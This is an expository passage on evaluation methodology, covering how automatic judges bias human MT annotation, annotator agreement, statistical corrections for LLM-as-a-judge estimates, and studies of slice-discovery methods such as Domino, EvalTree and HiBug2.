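Hiding the judge's marks is easier, but evaluators then lose marks that would help them find errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had 18 professional translators revise existing MQM annotations of news translations. The marks came from the same translator, another translator or an automatic system, and the researchers didn't tell the translators which. The ranges below cover the two language pairs, Chinese–English and English–German.

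| Origin of existing marks | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | New marks per 100 existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41 |
| Another translator | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59 |
| Automatic system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202 |

The translators rejected or changed about half of the automatic marks and added many of their own, so they plainly didn't just approve what they were shown. Starting from automatic marks also brought their annotations closer to those that human evaluators reached after two passes.

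To test for overreliance, Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document per language pair. They picked one or two words at random where none of the three original translators had found an error, labelled them as a major error, and mixed these marks with genuine ones. They expected the translators to keep almost none of the false marks, but the translators left 12.8 percent unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8 percent in English–German. A few translators accounted for much of this. The median translator kept 8.8 percent in one language pair and 13.5 percent in the other, but one English–German translator kept 78.8 percent.

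These rates are rough because they come from only one document per language pair. They may also be too low here, since translators can dismiss a mark on random words more easily than a judge's plausible mistake. Even so, they are high enough to create a false lift. Suppose the true error rate is 20 percent in both groups, but the judge puts a false major mark on 40 percent of the correct lease translations and 10 percent of the correct comparison translations. If translators keep a quarter of those marks, the measured error rate rises by 8 points for leases and 2 points for the comparison group, which creates a 6-point lift although the true rates are equal. Such an imbalance in false marks is likely when the same judge helped to find the slice.

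*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) gave professional translators ESA forms with an automatic system's error marks already filled in. The finished forms had 1.63 errors per segment, against 0.45 when annotators started from a blank form, and the average score was 76.7 instead of 81.8. Some of that gap comes from the difference in annotators, because the 0.45 came from the bilingual group in a study by Kocmi and colleagues, and the translators in that study marked 1.00 without help. The assisted translators accepted fewer of the system's marks after it made a visible mistake, going from 84 percent just before a document in which it missed planted nonsense to 73 percent just after.

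Crowd workers seem more easily influenced. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 of them. Those who saw a language model's suggestions while labelling conversations often adopted them, and the model's measured performance rose significantly when it was graded against the resulting labels. The task was subjective, so a wrong suggestion was harder to recognize than a mistranslated legal term. But the same circularity would arise if a judge's marks influenced the translators who were supposed to check that judge.

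Evaluators can use the judge's marks without making the test circular if they see them only after recording their own judgments. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes in text, annotators recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. For a slice test, the hit rate should come from the evaluators' first judgments, and a second pass with the marks visible can count the errors they missed.

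### Measuring agreement between evaluators

Raw agreement is misleading because evaluators often agree by chance. If two translators each marked a random 30 percent of sentences as having major errors, they would still agree on about 58 percent of sentences (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing their agreement above chance by the most they could achieve above chance. If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

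Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to scores and to more than two evaluators. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means evaluators disagree systematically. Researchers commonly require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

Translation evaluators seldom reach an agreement of 0.667 on long texts. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a study from Apple, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) collected two independent rounds of professional MQM annotation for 70 language pairs. The texts were web passages of several paragraphs, typically about 140 words long. Agreement on the scores was below that level for nearly every pair, with exceptions such as Russian–English. The researchers doubt that 0.667 is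 a realistic standard for such a difficult task.

They also measured agreement on individual errors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if each evaluator's marks cover most of the other's. F1 was 0.36 for marks that overlapped by at least one character, and 0.18 for deciding which passages had no errors. Defining a hit as "any error" would be close to meaningless on texts this long, because two professionals hardly agree on which passages are clean. Agreement on clean segments was higher, at 0.47, in a separate set of ESA annotations from WMT.

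Restricting hits to major errors doesn't always improve agreement. On older WMT data, Almaghout and colleagues found better agreement on major errors than on minor ones, 0.45 against 0.33, but on the long web passages the order reversed, 0.20 against 0.27. A hit rate, however, only requires evaluators to agree that the sentence contains a major error, not to mark the same words. Kocmi and colleagues found that two ESA groups marked an error somewhere in the same segment 84.8 percent of the time for major errors and 66.6 percent for errors of any severity. Scores from 0 to 100 are also noisy. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators who scored the same English–Japanese translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average. Short items and a yes-or-no verdict on major errors are therefore a better choice than exact spans or total scores.

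Almaghout and colleagues also compared four language models with the human annotators. On 25 of the 70 language pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans significantly more than the humans agreed with each other, and on 7 it agreed significantly less. However, 20 of those 25 were pairs without English, where human agreement was weakest. The researchers warn against using the result to justify replacing people.

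High agreement can also mislead. For translations into Egyptian Arabic, human agreement on ESA scores was above 0.90, mostly because about 60 percent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and annotators gave those zero. The language models scored these translations highly, despite explicit instructions to give them zero. A discovery method that used such a model as its judge would have missed the system's largest failure.

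Broken blinding makes it easier to confirm a false slice, but mistakes that evaluators make at the same rates in every group only shrink the measured lift. The measured lift equals the true lift times (d − f), where d is the share of bad translations that evaluators catch and f is the share of good ones that they wrongly mark. With d at 80 percent and f at 10 percent, a true lift of 15 points is measured as 10.5 points, and the team needs about 290 items per group instead of 135. Low agreement therefore makes it easier to miss a real slice.

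Adjudication can recover some of the loss. When two translators disagree about whether a sentence has a major error, a third reads both sets of marks, without knowing which group the sentence belongs to, and decides. This doesn't catch errors that both translators overlooked. If each independently misses 30 percent of bad translations, both miss 9 percent, so the adjudicator should also read a random sample of the sentences that both passed. The team must apply the same rules to all groups. It should also publish the original judgments and the translators' agreement in each group next to the adjudicated rates, so that readers can see whether a lift appears only after adjudication, which would be a reason to doubt it.

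### Spending scarce expert time

An automatic judge can score thousands of translations for less than the cost of a day's expert work. The team can combine the two by letting the judge score everything, having experts rate a random subsample, and using the subsample to correct the judge. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the estimate is

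corrected error rate = judge's rate on all items − (judge's rate − experts' rate on the subsample)

Suppose the judge flags 390 of 1,000 lease translations (39 percent). Experts rate a random 150 of them and find major errors in 54 (36 percent), while the judge flagged 60 of the same 150 (40 percent). The judge's rate is 4 points too high on this subsample, so the corrected rate for all 1,000 is 39 minus 4, or 35 percent. The experts' ratings remove the judge's bias, and the judge's verdicts on the other 850 translations show that the subsample was slightly harder than the rest.

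How much the judge contributes depends on its correlation with the experts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of expert ratings that the combined data are worth:

effective ratings = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

In this formula, n is the number of items that experts rated, N is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between judge and experts. If 44 of the judge's 60 flags in the lease example were right, ρ² would be 0.40, and the 150 expert ratings combined with the judge would give about the same precision as 228 expert ratings alone. The formula assumes a refined version of the method that gives a noisy judge less weight. In the example, the best weight would be 0.62, which changes the estimate to 35.4 percent.

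Arawjo's simulations suggest that the method is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and the judge is hardly worth using below 0.2. The guidance is to collect at least 30 expert ratings per group, drawn completely at random, and to avoid adjusting the judge's prompt on the items later used to correct it, because the judge would then look better on those items than it really is.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees well with human raters. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which many papers would call almost perfect, but uncorrected tests still produced false positives about 37 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. In another example, with simulated scores, a judge that favored long answers agreed closely with human ratings (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but its bias almost exactly canceled out a true improvement of 1.5 points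 out of 25. A comparison depends on whether the judge errs differently in the two groups, which a single overall agreement figure can't show.

A judge that guided the search is probably harsher on leases than on the comparison group, so the team has to draw a random subsample from each group and correct each error rate separately. A single correction for the pooled data would not remove this difference in bias from the lift. Using a judge that was not used in discovery also helps, though it may make some of the same mistakes.

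Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction from medical screening. It divides the judge's excess flags by its ability to tell bad translations from good ones:

corrected error rate = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

In this formula, d is the share of bad translations the judge catches and f is the share of good ones it wrongly flags, both estimated from the expert ratings. In the lease example, d is 44/54 and f is 16/96, which gives an estimate of 34.5 percent. Lee and colleagues show that this estimate stays unbiased when the expert-rated items have a different mix of good and bad outputs from the full set, as long as d and f are the same in both. If the judge is harsher on leases than on news, d and f differ between the two groups, so this method too needs separate expert ratings for each group.

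Both corrections still need expert labels. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 90 percent of correct outputs, rejects 70 percent of wrong ones and approves 30 percent overall. They calculate that even with unlimited scores from this judge, an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 expert-labelled examples. They recommend first rating ten correct and ten wrong outputs to estimate whether the judge's errors on correct or wrong outputs add more uncertainty, then collecting more outputs of that kind.

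Filtering is another way to save expert time, but it serves a different purpose. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study cases where AI produces many candidate solutions to hard mathematical problems, few of them valid, and experts can't read them all. They want a program to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while discarding no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, for instance 5 percent. If a share p of candidates is valid, the number that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

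1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / [p(1 − W)]

where R is the share of invalid solutions that the program rejects and W is the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. On a set of competition problems with W limited to 5 percent, a majority-style vote among repeated model judgments rejected 38.4 percent of invalid solutions. Nie and colleagues' method, OSVerify, rejected 70.4 percent. If one candidate in twenty were valid, experts would read about 7 candidates per valid solution instead of 13. Across their benchmarks, the method cut the number of invalid solutions for experts to review by 46 percent on average, and by 57 percent after further training.

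In OSVerify, one model searches the solution part by part for possible errors, and then a model checks each proposed error separately. Checking a specific error is easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.90 at ranking bad cases above good ones when it judged proposed errors, compared with 0.68 when it judged whole solutions (0.5 is chance).

A translation team could use such a filter to find convincing examples of a failure or to spare experts many false alarms. The team can't compute a hit rate from the translations that pass, because the experts never see the ones the filter removed. The two-stage idea could still help with measurement if it produces a judge that correlates better with translators. With 150 expert ratings out of 1,000 items, raising ρ² from 0.4 to 0.6 would make those ratings as informative as about 306 ratings, up from 228.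 Nie and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a single serious error invalidates a proof, whereas translation errors are more often a matter of degree.

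## Experiments with planted failures and held-out data

Researchers can test a slice discovery method without evaluators if they already know what the model gets wrong. They can plant a weakness, for example by training an image classifier on data in which one kind of bird is very rare, and check whether the method reports it. They can also use held-out data that already have labels to check whether the method's slices contain new errors. In both cases, researchers identify errors from the dataset's existing labels rather than from professionals' judgments.

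### Domino and its 1,235 planted failures

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a discovery method of that name and a benchmark of planted failures that newer methods still use. One of their examples is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the model can learn to look for the drain and then miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a drain, a method has to find this group from the images themselves. Domino does so in three steps:

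1. A neural network trained on images paired with text converts each image into an embedding. It can embed words too, so a picture of a banana and the word "banana" end up close together.
2. A mixture model sorts the images into 25 groups. It assumes that each group has its own region of the embedding space, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions.
3. For each group it reports, Domino averages the embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches the remainder. For photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, it chose among 10,000 words that are frequent on Wikipedia.

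The mixture model looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable. It scores each image with a sum that has one term per group:

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × [P(label | group) × P(prediction | group)]^γ

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions affect the grouping. With γ at zero, Domino would group images by appearance alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10, which favors groups whose members share the same mistake, such as empty skies that the classifier labelled as birds. Domino then keeps the groups in which predictions differ most from the correct labels.

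The researchers planted failures by altering training data in three ways. They made a subclass rare, made the class correlate with another property (as with the drains), or gave some examples of a subclass the wrong label. They trained a model on each altered dataset and kept the case only if accuracy was at least 10 points lower inside the planted slice than outside it. This left 984 cases with photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity.

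Domino found slices in one set of examples and then sorted a separate test set into them. The main score, precision-at-10, is how many of the ten test examples that best fit a discovered slice belong to the planted slice. By this measure, Domino recovered 36 percent of the planted slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

That figure may be too low, because a model trained on altered data can have other real weaknesses, and a method's score does not rise when it finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated predictions that were right 40 percent of the time inside the planted slice and 75 or 80 percent outside it, with the other errors scattered at random. Scores were often higher on these simulated models, where precision-at-10 averaged 57 percent for photographs and 77 percent for X-rays.

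In another respect the score is generous, because it uses only the discovered slice that best matches the planted one. A user who doesn't already know the model's weaknesses sees all the slices and can't tell which are real. The 36 percent is the share of known weaknesses that Domino finds, but a team about to pay for expert evaluation needs to know what share of the reported slices are real. A method could find every planted weakness and still report several false slices for each one.

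A much simpler method also beat Domino on planted correlations in photographs. It groups examples by correct label and predicted label, so all the missed collapsed lungs, for example, go in one group. Correlations account for 706 of the 1,235 cases. But on rare subclasses and wrong labels in photographs, Domino's precision-at-10 was about twice that of the next-best method.

Domino gave the exact name of the planted slice in 35 percent of cases, according to the paper's summary. On photographs, with synonyms also accepted, it ranked the correct name first for 35 percent of rare slices, 41 percent of correlations and 39 percent of slices with wrong labels. The correct name was among its top ten phrases about half the time. A team that used Domino's first description to collect new examples would therefore usually collect the wrong ones, unless a person could name the slice better by looking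 at the images. Johnson and colleagues later tested whether people could do this.

### EvalTree: testing the description

Precision-at-10 depends on which examples a slice contains, not on its description. In EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues test the description by checking whether a language model does badly on held-out questions that fit it.

EvalTree has a language model describe the skill that each benchmark question requires, then converts these descriptions into embeddings. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into 2 to 10 groups and keeps splitting each group until only single questions remain. The language model then summarizes the skills in each group, starting with the smallest groups. The result is a tree with broad skills near the top and narrow ones further down.

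The program finds weaknesses by running a binomial test at each node of the tree. The user chooses a threshold accuracy, and the test calculates how likely the model would be to get so few answers right if its true accuracy equalled the threshold. The program reports a node if that probability is below 5 percent both at the node and at every child node with at least 20 questions. Checking the child nodes stops it from reporting "algebra" when the model is weak only in abstract algebra.

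With a threshold of 40 percent, a node of only six questions passes if the model gets all of them wrong, since a model with a true accuracy of 40 percent would do so 4.7 percent of the time (0.6⁶). Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of nodes they test and leave any adjustment to the choice of threshold, so the results on held-out questions matter more than the p-values.

**Accuracy on held-out questions.** The researchers split 5,000 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH into 4,000 for finding weaknesses and 1,000 for testing. GPT-4o mini read each test problem with its solution and decided whether it required a given skill. The researchers compared EvalTree with two other methods, TextDiff and QualEval. TextDiff shows a language model 50 failed and 50 solved problems and asks it to name the weaknesses. QualEval sorts all the problems into a flat list of 20 skills and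 picks those with the lowest accuracy.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, solved 48.7 percent of the test problems. Its accuracy averaged 35.4 percent on problems that matched TextDiff's ten weaknesses and 38.5 percent on those that matched QualEval's ten. EvalTree's average was the lowest of the three, whether the researchers asked for at least one weakness or at least twenty. So even the two rival methods' descriptions predicted new errors, with accuracy on the matching problems 10 to 13 points below the overall figure.

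Individual descriptions were less reliable. TextDiff listed matrices and determinants as a weakness, but Llama solved 60 percent of the matching problems. Some samples must also be small. Llama's score of 11.11 percent on trigonometric equations, for example, could be one problem out of nine.

The comparison is slightly optimistic for all three methods, because the researchers plotted the lowest test accuracy that any threshold produced, so the test data helped choose the threshold. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o mini may match problems with long solutions to almost any description, because these problems tend to use more skills. They also tend to be harder, so accuracy would then look low even for skills that Llama applies reliably. A comparison group with equally long solutions would show how much of the gap is due to solution length.

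Zeng and colleagues also ran a check that didn't use these matching decisions, placing test questions in the tree by their embeddings. Accuracy in the weak branches was generally below the threshold on the test questions too. This supports the way the tree groups questions, but not necessarily the descriptions of those groups.

**Recovery of planted weaknesses.** The researchers wrote ten weaknesses for MATH and simulated results for a model with exactly those weaknesses. The chance of a correct answer was 0.7 × dᵐ, where m is the number of planted weaknesses the problem involves. With d at 0.2, accuracy falls from 70 percent on problems that involve none of them to 14 percent on problems that involve one and 2.8 percent on problems that involve two. The table shows how well ten reported weaknesses from each method matched the planted ones in this setting.

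| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Precision is the share of a reported weakness's problems that involve a planted weakness, averaged over the reported weaknesses. Recall is the share of a planted weakness's problems that the report covers, averaged over the planted weaknesses. The other methods have high recall because their descriptions are broad. For example, one planted weakness was in Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree named the formulas, while TextDiff reported trouble with "the properties of polynomials and their roots".

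These weaknesses are much larger than most a team would look for. Even the mildest setting (d = 0.5) halves accuracy from 70 to 35 percent, a drop of 35 points, compared with 15 in the leasehold example. The test shows that EvalTree is more specific than the competing methods when weaknesses are severe, but not whether it would detect modest ones.

**Gains from targeted training.** Zeng and colleagues generated 128 practice problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found and trained Llama on them. Its accuracy on the MATH test problems rose from 48.7 to 52.4 percent, 2.5 times the gain from general mathematics problems. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, another model improved from 29.2 to 36.9 percent. Problems aimed at the weaknesses identified by TextDiff or QualEval helped less.

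These gains are averages over the whole test, so they don't show that the named skills were the ones that improved. They also depend on the clustering algorithm used to build the tree. When the researchers used a different one, the DS-1000 score reached only 33.4 percent, and the gain was a little over half as large.

### What newer methods count as success

Precision-at-10 is still a common measure for images. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* proposes a method that links each image to its nearest neighbors and searches for a subset with high loss and many internal links. On 886 cases from Domino's benchmark, its precision-at-10 was 47 to 61 percent, depending on the type of planted failure, compared with 36 to 53 percent for Domino. The paper also measures coherence by the number of internal links, but the method maximizes that number directly, so its high score is weak evidence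 that the slices are coherent.

Ten images are only a small part of most slices, so *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also measured what share of the whole slice belongs to the planted group. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, mostly shows land birds in front of land and water birds in front of water, so classifiers tend to fail when the background doesn't match the bird. With an ordinary classifier, 53 percent of Domino's top ten images belonged to the planted group, but only 5 percent of the whole slice did. New images resembling the whole slice would therefore mostly test something other than the planted failure.

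Their own method, CB-SLICE, works only with classifiers that first predict named properties, such as a bird's size, and then use them to predict the class. It also requires a dataset with labels for these properties. On one such classifier, CB-SLICE scored 83 percent for the top ten and 76 percent for the whole slice, while Domino scored 62 and 24 percent. CB-SLICE's slices contain only misclassified images, which makes the planted group easier to isolate but means the slices alone can't provide an error rate.

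Recovering a group also provides little information about how often the model fails on it. Konforti and colleagues report that their classifier correctly labeled about 80 percent of land birds over water. Even if a method identified this group perfectly, the classifier would get only about 20 percent of the new images it selected wrong.

Planted tests can favor methods that have access to the planted property. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use the written reports and scan metadata that accompany chest X-rays. In one experiment, they made side views rare among patients with enlarged hearts. The metadata recorded the viewing angle, and precision-at-10 was 91 percent with metadata alone, compared with 62 percent with images alone. When they planted wrong labels instead, only three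 of the seven combinations of inputs beat the baseline, which was the share of all misclassified images that had the planted property.

The method returned up to five slices per run, and Liu and colleagues scored the best one. A fifth of the test images belonged to the planted group, so a random set of ten would score 20 percent on average, but the best of five random sets would score about 35 percent. Most of their results are well above 35 percent, though the margin is smaller than a comparison with 20 percent would suggest.

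Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, come closer to a test of prediction. Their program has a language model list properties that might matter, such as background clutter, and tag every image. It then reports combinations of tags that cover at least 10 images and on which performance is at least 20 points below the overall level. It reported 1,086 such slices for one classifier of five kinds of bear. Some of these may be due to chance, because a classifier that is right 78 percent of the time on every kind of image would still fall at least 20 points short on about 5 percent of ten-image slices.

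The program also predicts weak slices that the search did not find. It either replaces one tag in a known weak slice with a similar tag, or asks a language model to suggest difficult combinations of tags without telling it anything about the model under test. The table shows how far performance on these predicted slices fell below the overall level.

| Source of the prediction | Image classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
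|---|---|---|---|
| Known weak slice with one tag replaced | 7.6% | 34.5% | 64.6% |
| Language model's suggestion | 18.4% | 27.2% | 18.0% |

Both approaches predicted lower performance on all three tasks. The second row is a useful baseline for the first. Information about known errors helped greatly in object detection, but the language model's suggestions were better in image classification.

Chen and colleagues also used their weak slices to choose new training images. Adding 500 of these images raised the bear classifier's accuracy on a separate test set from 78.0 to 83.9 percent, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7 percent. About three fifths of the gain therefore came from having more data. In object detection, targeted images raised the score from 65.1 to 68.3, while random images raised it only to 65.5.

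### Failures that nobody planted

Someone has to specify a failure before planting it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* argues that benchmarks built on planted failures depend on the data's existing labels and may miss failures those labels don't capture.

*GH-ESD* partly addresses this problem with a benchmark of real failures. Three experienced vision researchers studied the errors of five models that locate or outline objects in images, and defined 42 slices. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors belonged to which slice. The paper's own method had a precision-at-10 of 73 percent on object detection, compared with 63 percent for the best competing method. But to get a clean answer key, the team replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer, so no method could find a weakness that the three researchers had overlooked.

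Konforti and colleagues also found a failure they hadn't planted. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, their classifier often read a 3 on the right as a 2. They assessed such slices only by inspecting examples, because precision-at-10 requires a planted group for comparison. Since the digits have labels, they could easily test this slice on new images by counting how often the classifier misreads a 3 with the same features and comparing that with its other errors.

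Held-out data can confirm an unplanted failure of this sort, but only for data from the same source. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite a study of pneumonia detectors that performed significantly worse at outside hospitals than at the hospital where they were developed. Held-out X-rays from the original hospital would not have revealed the problem. Zeng and colleagues did a limited test of whether weaknesses carry over to another source. They found weaknesses on MATH, then measured accuracy on a separate set of college mathematics problems. Accuracy on the problems that matched these weaknesses generally fell as they made the threshold for a weakness stricter, which suggests the weaknesses carried over to some extent.

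Held-out data also can't correct labels that are wrong in the same way throughout. EvalTree found an example on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of requests that supposedly tested "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". Of these requests, 19.5 percent were toxic, compared with 4.7 percent across the site. When only one answer was toxic, voters preferred it 87 percent of the time. GPT-4 probably lost votes by refusing toxic requests.

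More votes from the same site would have confirmed this "weakness", because the new voters would have shared the preference. Likewise, an automatic translation judge that penalizes correct legal terms will also penalize them in held-out sentences, so the false slice will pass the test.

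## Studies in which people interpret discovered image slices

Johnson and colleagues tested how well people can work out what flagged images have in common when nobody planted the failure, and whether their descriptions hold for other images. Someone has to do this in ordinary use, whereas researchers who plant a failure already know how to describe it.

### The Johnson study

The researchers tested ResNet-18, a small neural network that reports which objects appear in everyday photographs. They took the photographs from COCO, a large labelled collection, and looked for slices among images of five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted an error when the model missed an object that was in the picture.

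The slices came from three sources. Domino groups images that look alike and share the same mistake. PlaneSpot clusters images by the tested model's internal features and confidence. The third source was a random sample of errors, like those a developer might scroll through without a discovery tool. Each source supplied four slices per object, 60 in total.

Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning or computer vision each examined 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. They saw 20 images per slice, with the model's misses outlined in red. For each slice, they wrote one description of a group on which the model seemed to fail, marked the images that fitted it and rated how hard the slice was to describe. The study collected 180 descriptions, three for each slice.

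To test a description such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers ranked the giraffe photographs with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. They looked through the 80 closest matches and kept up to 40 that fit the description, without knowing which method had produced it or how the model had performed on the images. Then they compared the model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to the plain phrase "a photo of a giraffe". They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower on the images that fit it.

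The researchers found enough matching images (at least 15) to test 136 descriptions, of which 70 (51 percent) were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 73 percent for Domino, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007), and it stayed significant for every accuracy gap they tried from 10 to 40 points. Their test treats the descriptions as independent, although up to three describe the same slice. With a correlation of 0.5 between descriptions of the same slice, Domino's lead would still be about three standard errors.

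These percentages are the share of descriptions that were correct, not how often the model fails on images that fit them. The model found 88 percent of the airplanes in the comparison sample, so a description of airplanes counted as correct if accuracy fell below 68 percent. A team that collected new photographs to fit such a description might find that the model got two thirds of them right.

Students who saw a few random errors still described a real weakness about a third of the time, so Domino roughly doubled their success rate.

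### Why coherence did not predict correctness

Earlier evaluations often treated coherence as a sign that a discovery method works, on the assumption that if a person can find a description that fits most of a slice, the model must do badly on everything that fits it. Johnson and colleagues measured coherence as the number of images, out of 20, that the student marked as fitting the description. The average was 12.9 for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors. The students also found the Domino and PlaneSpot slices easier to describe than the random errors.

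Among the slices from the two tools, however, coherence had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06) or with the size of the accuracy gap (0.08). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all descriptions of the tools' slices. With about 85 descriptions, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.06 is roughly −0.16 to 0.27. A weak relationship is therefore possible, but coherence is not a substitute for testing the description.

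This is probably because the tools collect a group's failures and leave out its successes, as in the earlier example of stop signs in snow. Every image in a slice can then fit the description even if the model does no worse on the whole group.

Coherence nevertheless remains a common goal, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, published two years after the Johnson study, makes it part of the task. A coherent slice is easier to describe, but the description may still be false. Chen and colleagues had four machine-learning practitioners compare HiBug2 with its predecessor, HiBug, on bear images. All four preferred HiBug2 for coherence, coverage of relevant properties, practical insight and ease of use. Their preferences suggest that HiBug2 is pleasant to work with, but don't show whether people who use it reach correct conclusions.

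### Three readers of the same slice

The three students who examined each slice often interpreted the problem differently. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25 percent of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three descriptions differed for 30 percent. In one case of agreement, all three students described the slice as broccoli on pizza.

Even these figures depend on a lenient rule. The researchers counted a pair of descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators judged it so. Both annotators accepted only 26 of the 48 pairs counted.

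Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. In an early pilot, students could write freely and often combined two groups in one description, such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. The main study required a single group, so if a slice contained two kinds of failure, two careful participants could each pick a different one.

A slice therefore does not determine which new examples a team should collect for a test with professional evaluators. "Giraffes with people" and "giraffes behind fences" require different photographs and could have very different error rates, even if both descriptions came from the same 20 images. If a team tests only one reader's description and finds no higher error rate, it has ruled out that description, but another reader's might have predicted errors. Johnson and colleagues suggest having several people discuss the candidates.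 The team could also test every distinct description, but this would require more expert judgments and a correction for the extra tests.

### How firm the 73 percent is

The researchers also scored the descriptions with two other ways of choosing images. The first kept the same matching images but compared them with all images of the object. The second also changed CLIP's ranking, ordering candidates by how much better each image fitted the description than the object's name alone.

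| Images that fit the description | Comparison images | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | 100 closest to the object's name | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Closest to the description | All images of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name | All images of the object | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The order of the three sources never changes, but Domino's share of correct descriptions ranges from 53 to 89 percent because CLIP tends to retrieve easy images. The model found broccoli in 88 percent of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in 58 percent of all broccoli images. A group of average difficulty would therefore score 30 points lower than those 100 images and count as a weakness. Johnson and colleagues chose this comparison because CLIP had also retrieved the matching images, which are therefore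 probably easier than average too. The new ranking has the opposite problem of tending to retrieve hard images. In a trial with five descriptions, the model found the object in 47 percent of the matching images from the ordinary ranking and in 30 percent of those from the new one.

A random sample of everything that fits a description would avoid these distortions. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to find every example in a dataset that meets a written criterion. The paper recommends using discovery methods to generate hypotheses and complete slices to check them.

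The matching images also came from the same pool that the tools had searched, so a slice's own images could turn up again in the test of its description. Suppose the model finds 80 percent of giraffes whether or not zebras are present, and a slice contains 13 missed giraffes with zebras. If all 13 are among the 40 test images and the model finds 80 percent of the other 27, accuracy is 54 percent. This 26-point gap would be enough to confirm a false description. All three sources share this problem, but it may favor Domino. Domino used CLIP to group its images, so the images that CLIP retrieves for a description are more likely to include ones Domino had already selected.

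About 16 of the 44 untested descriptions concerned Domino slices. Even if all of those were wrong and every untested description of random errors were right, Domino would still lead by about 53 to 45 percent. But the descriptions that lacked 15 matching images probably include the rarest groups, which are also the hardest to test with fresh examples.

The choice of participants and model limits how far the result applies to professional settings. The students needed no special knowledge to recognize a giraffe, and Johnson and colleagues note that clinicians or content moderators might interpret slices in their own fields differently. The model missed between 17 and 42 percent of the objects in each class, so the tools had many errors to group. With a stronger model, which makes fewer errors, there could be fewer broad weaknesses to find, and more of the reported slices could be chance groupings.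 No evaluator checked the labels, so some of the recorded misses could be labelling mistakes.

### VISLIX: engineers find labelling errors

Experienced developers are more likely to notice bad labels. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) interviewed six researchers and engineers who build driver-assistance systems and had worked in the field for an average of 6.7 years. Their tool of the same name clusters an object detector's false alarms and misses, and language models write an explanation for each cluster. The experts thought aloud as they spent half an hour exploring slices from two of four detectors, which located cars, people, chairs and dogs.

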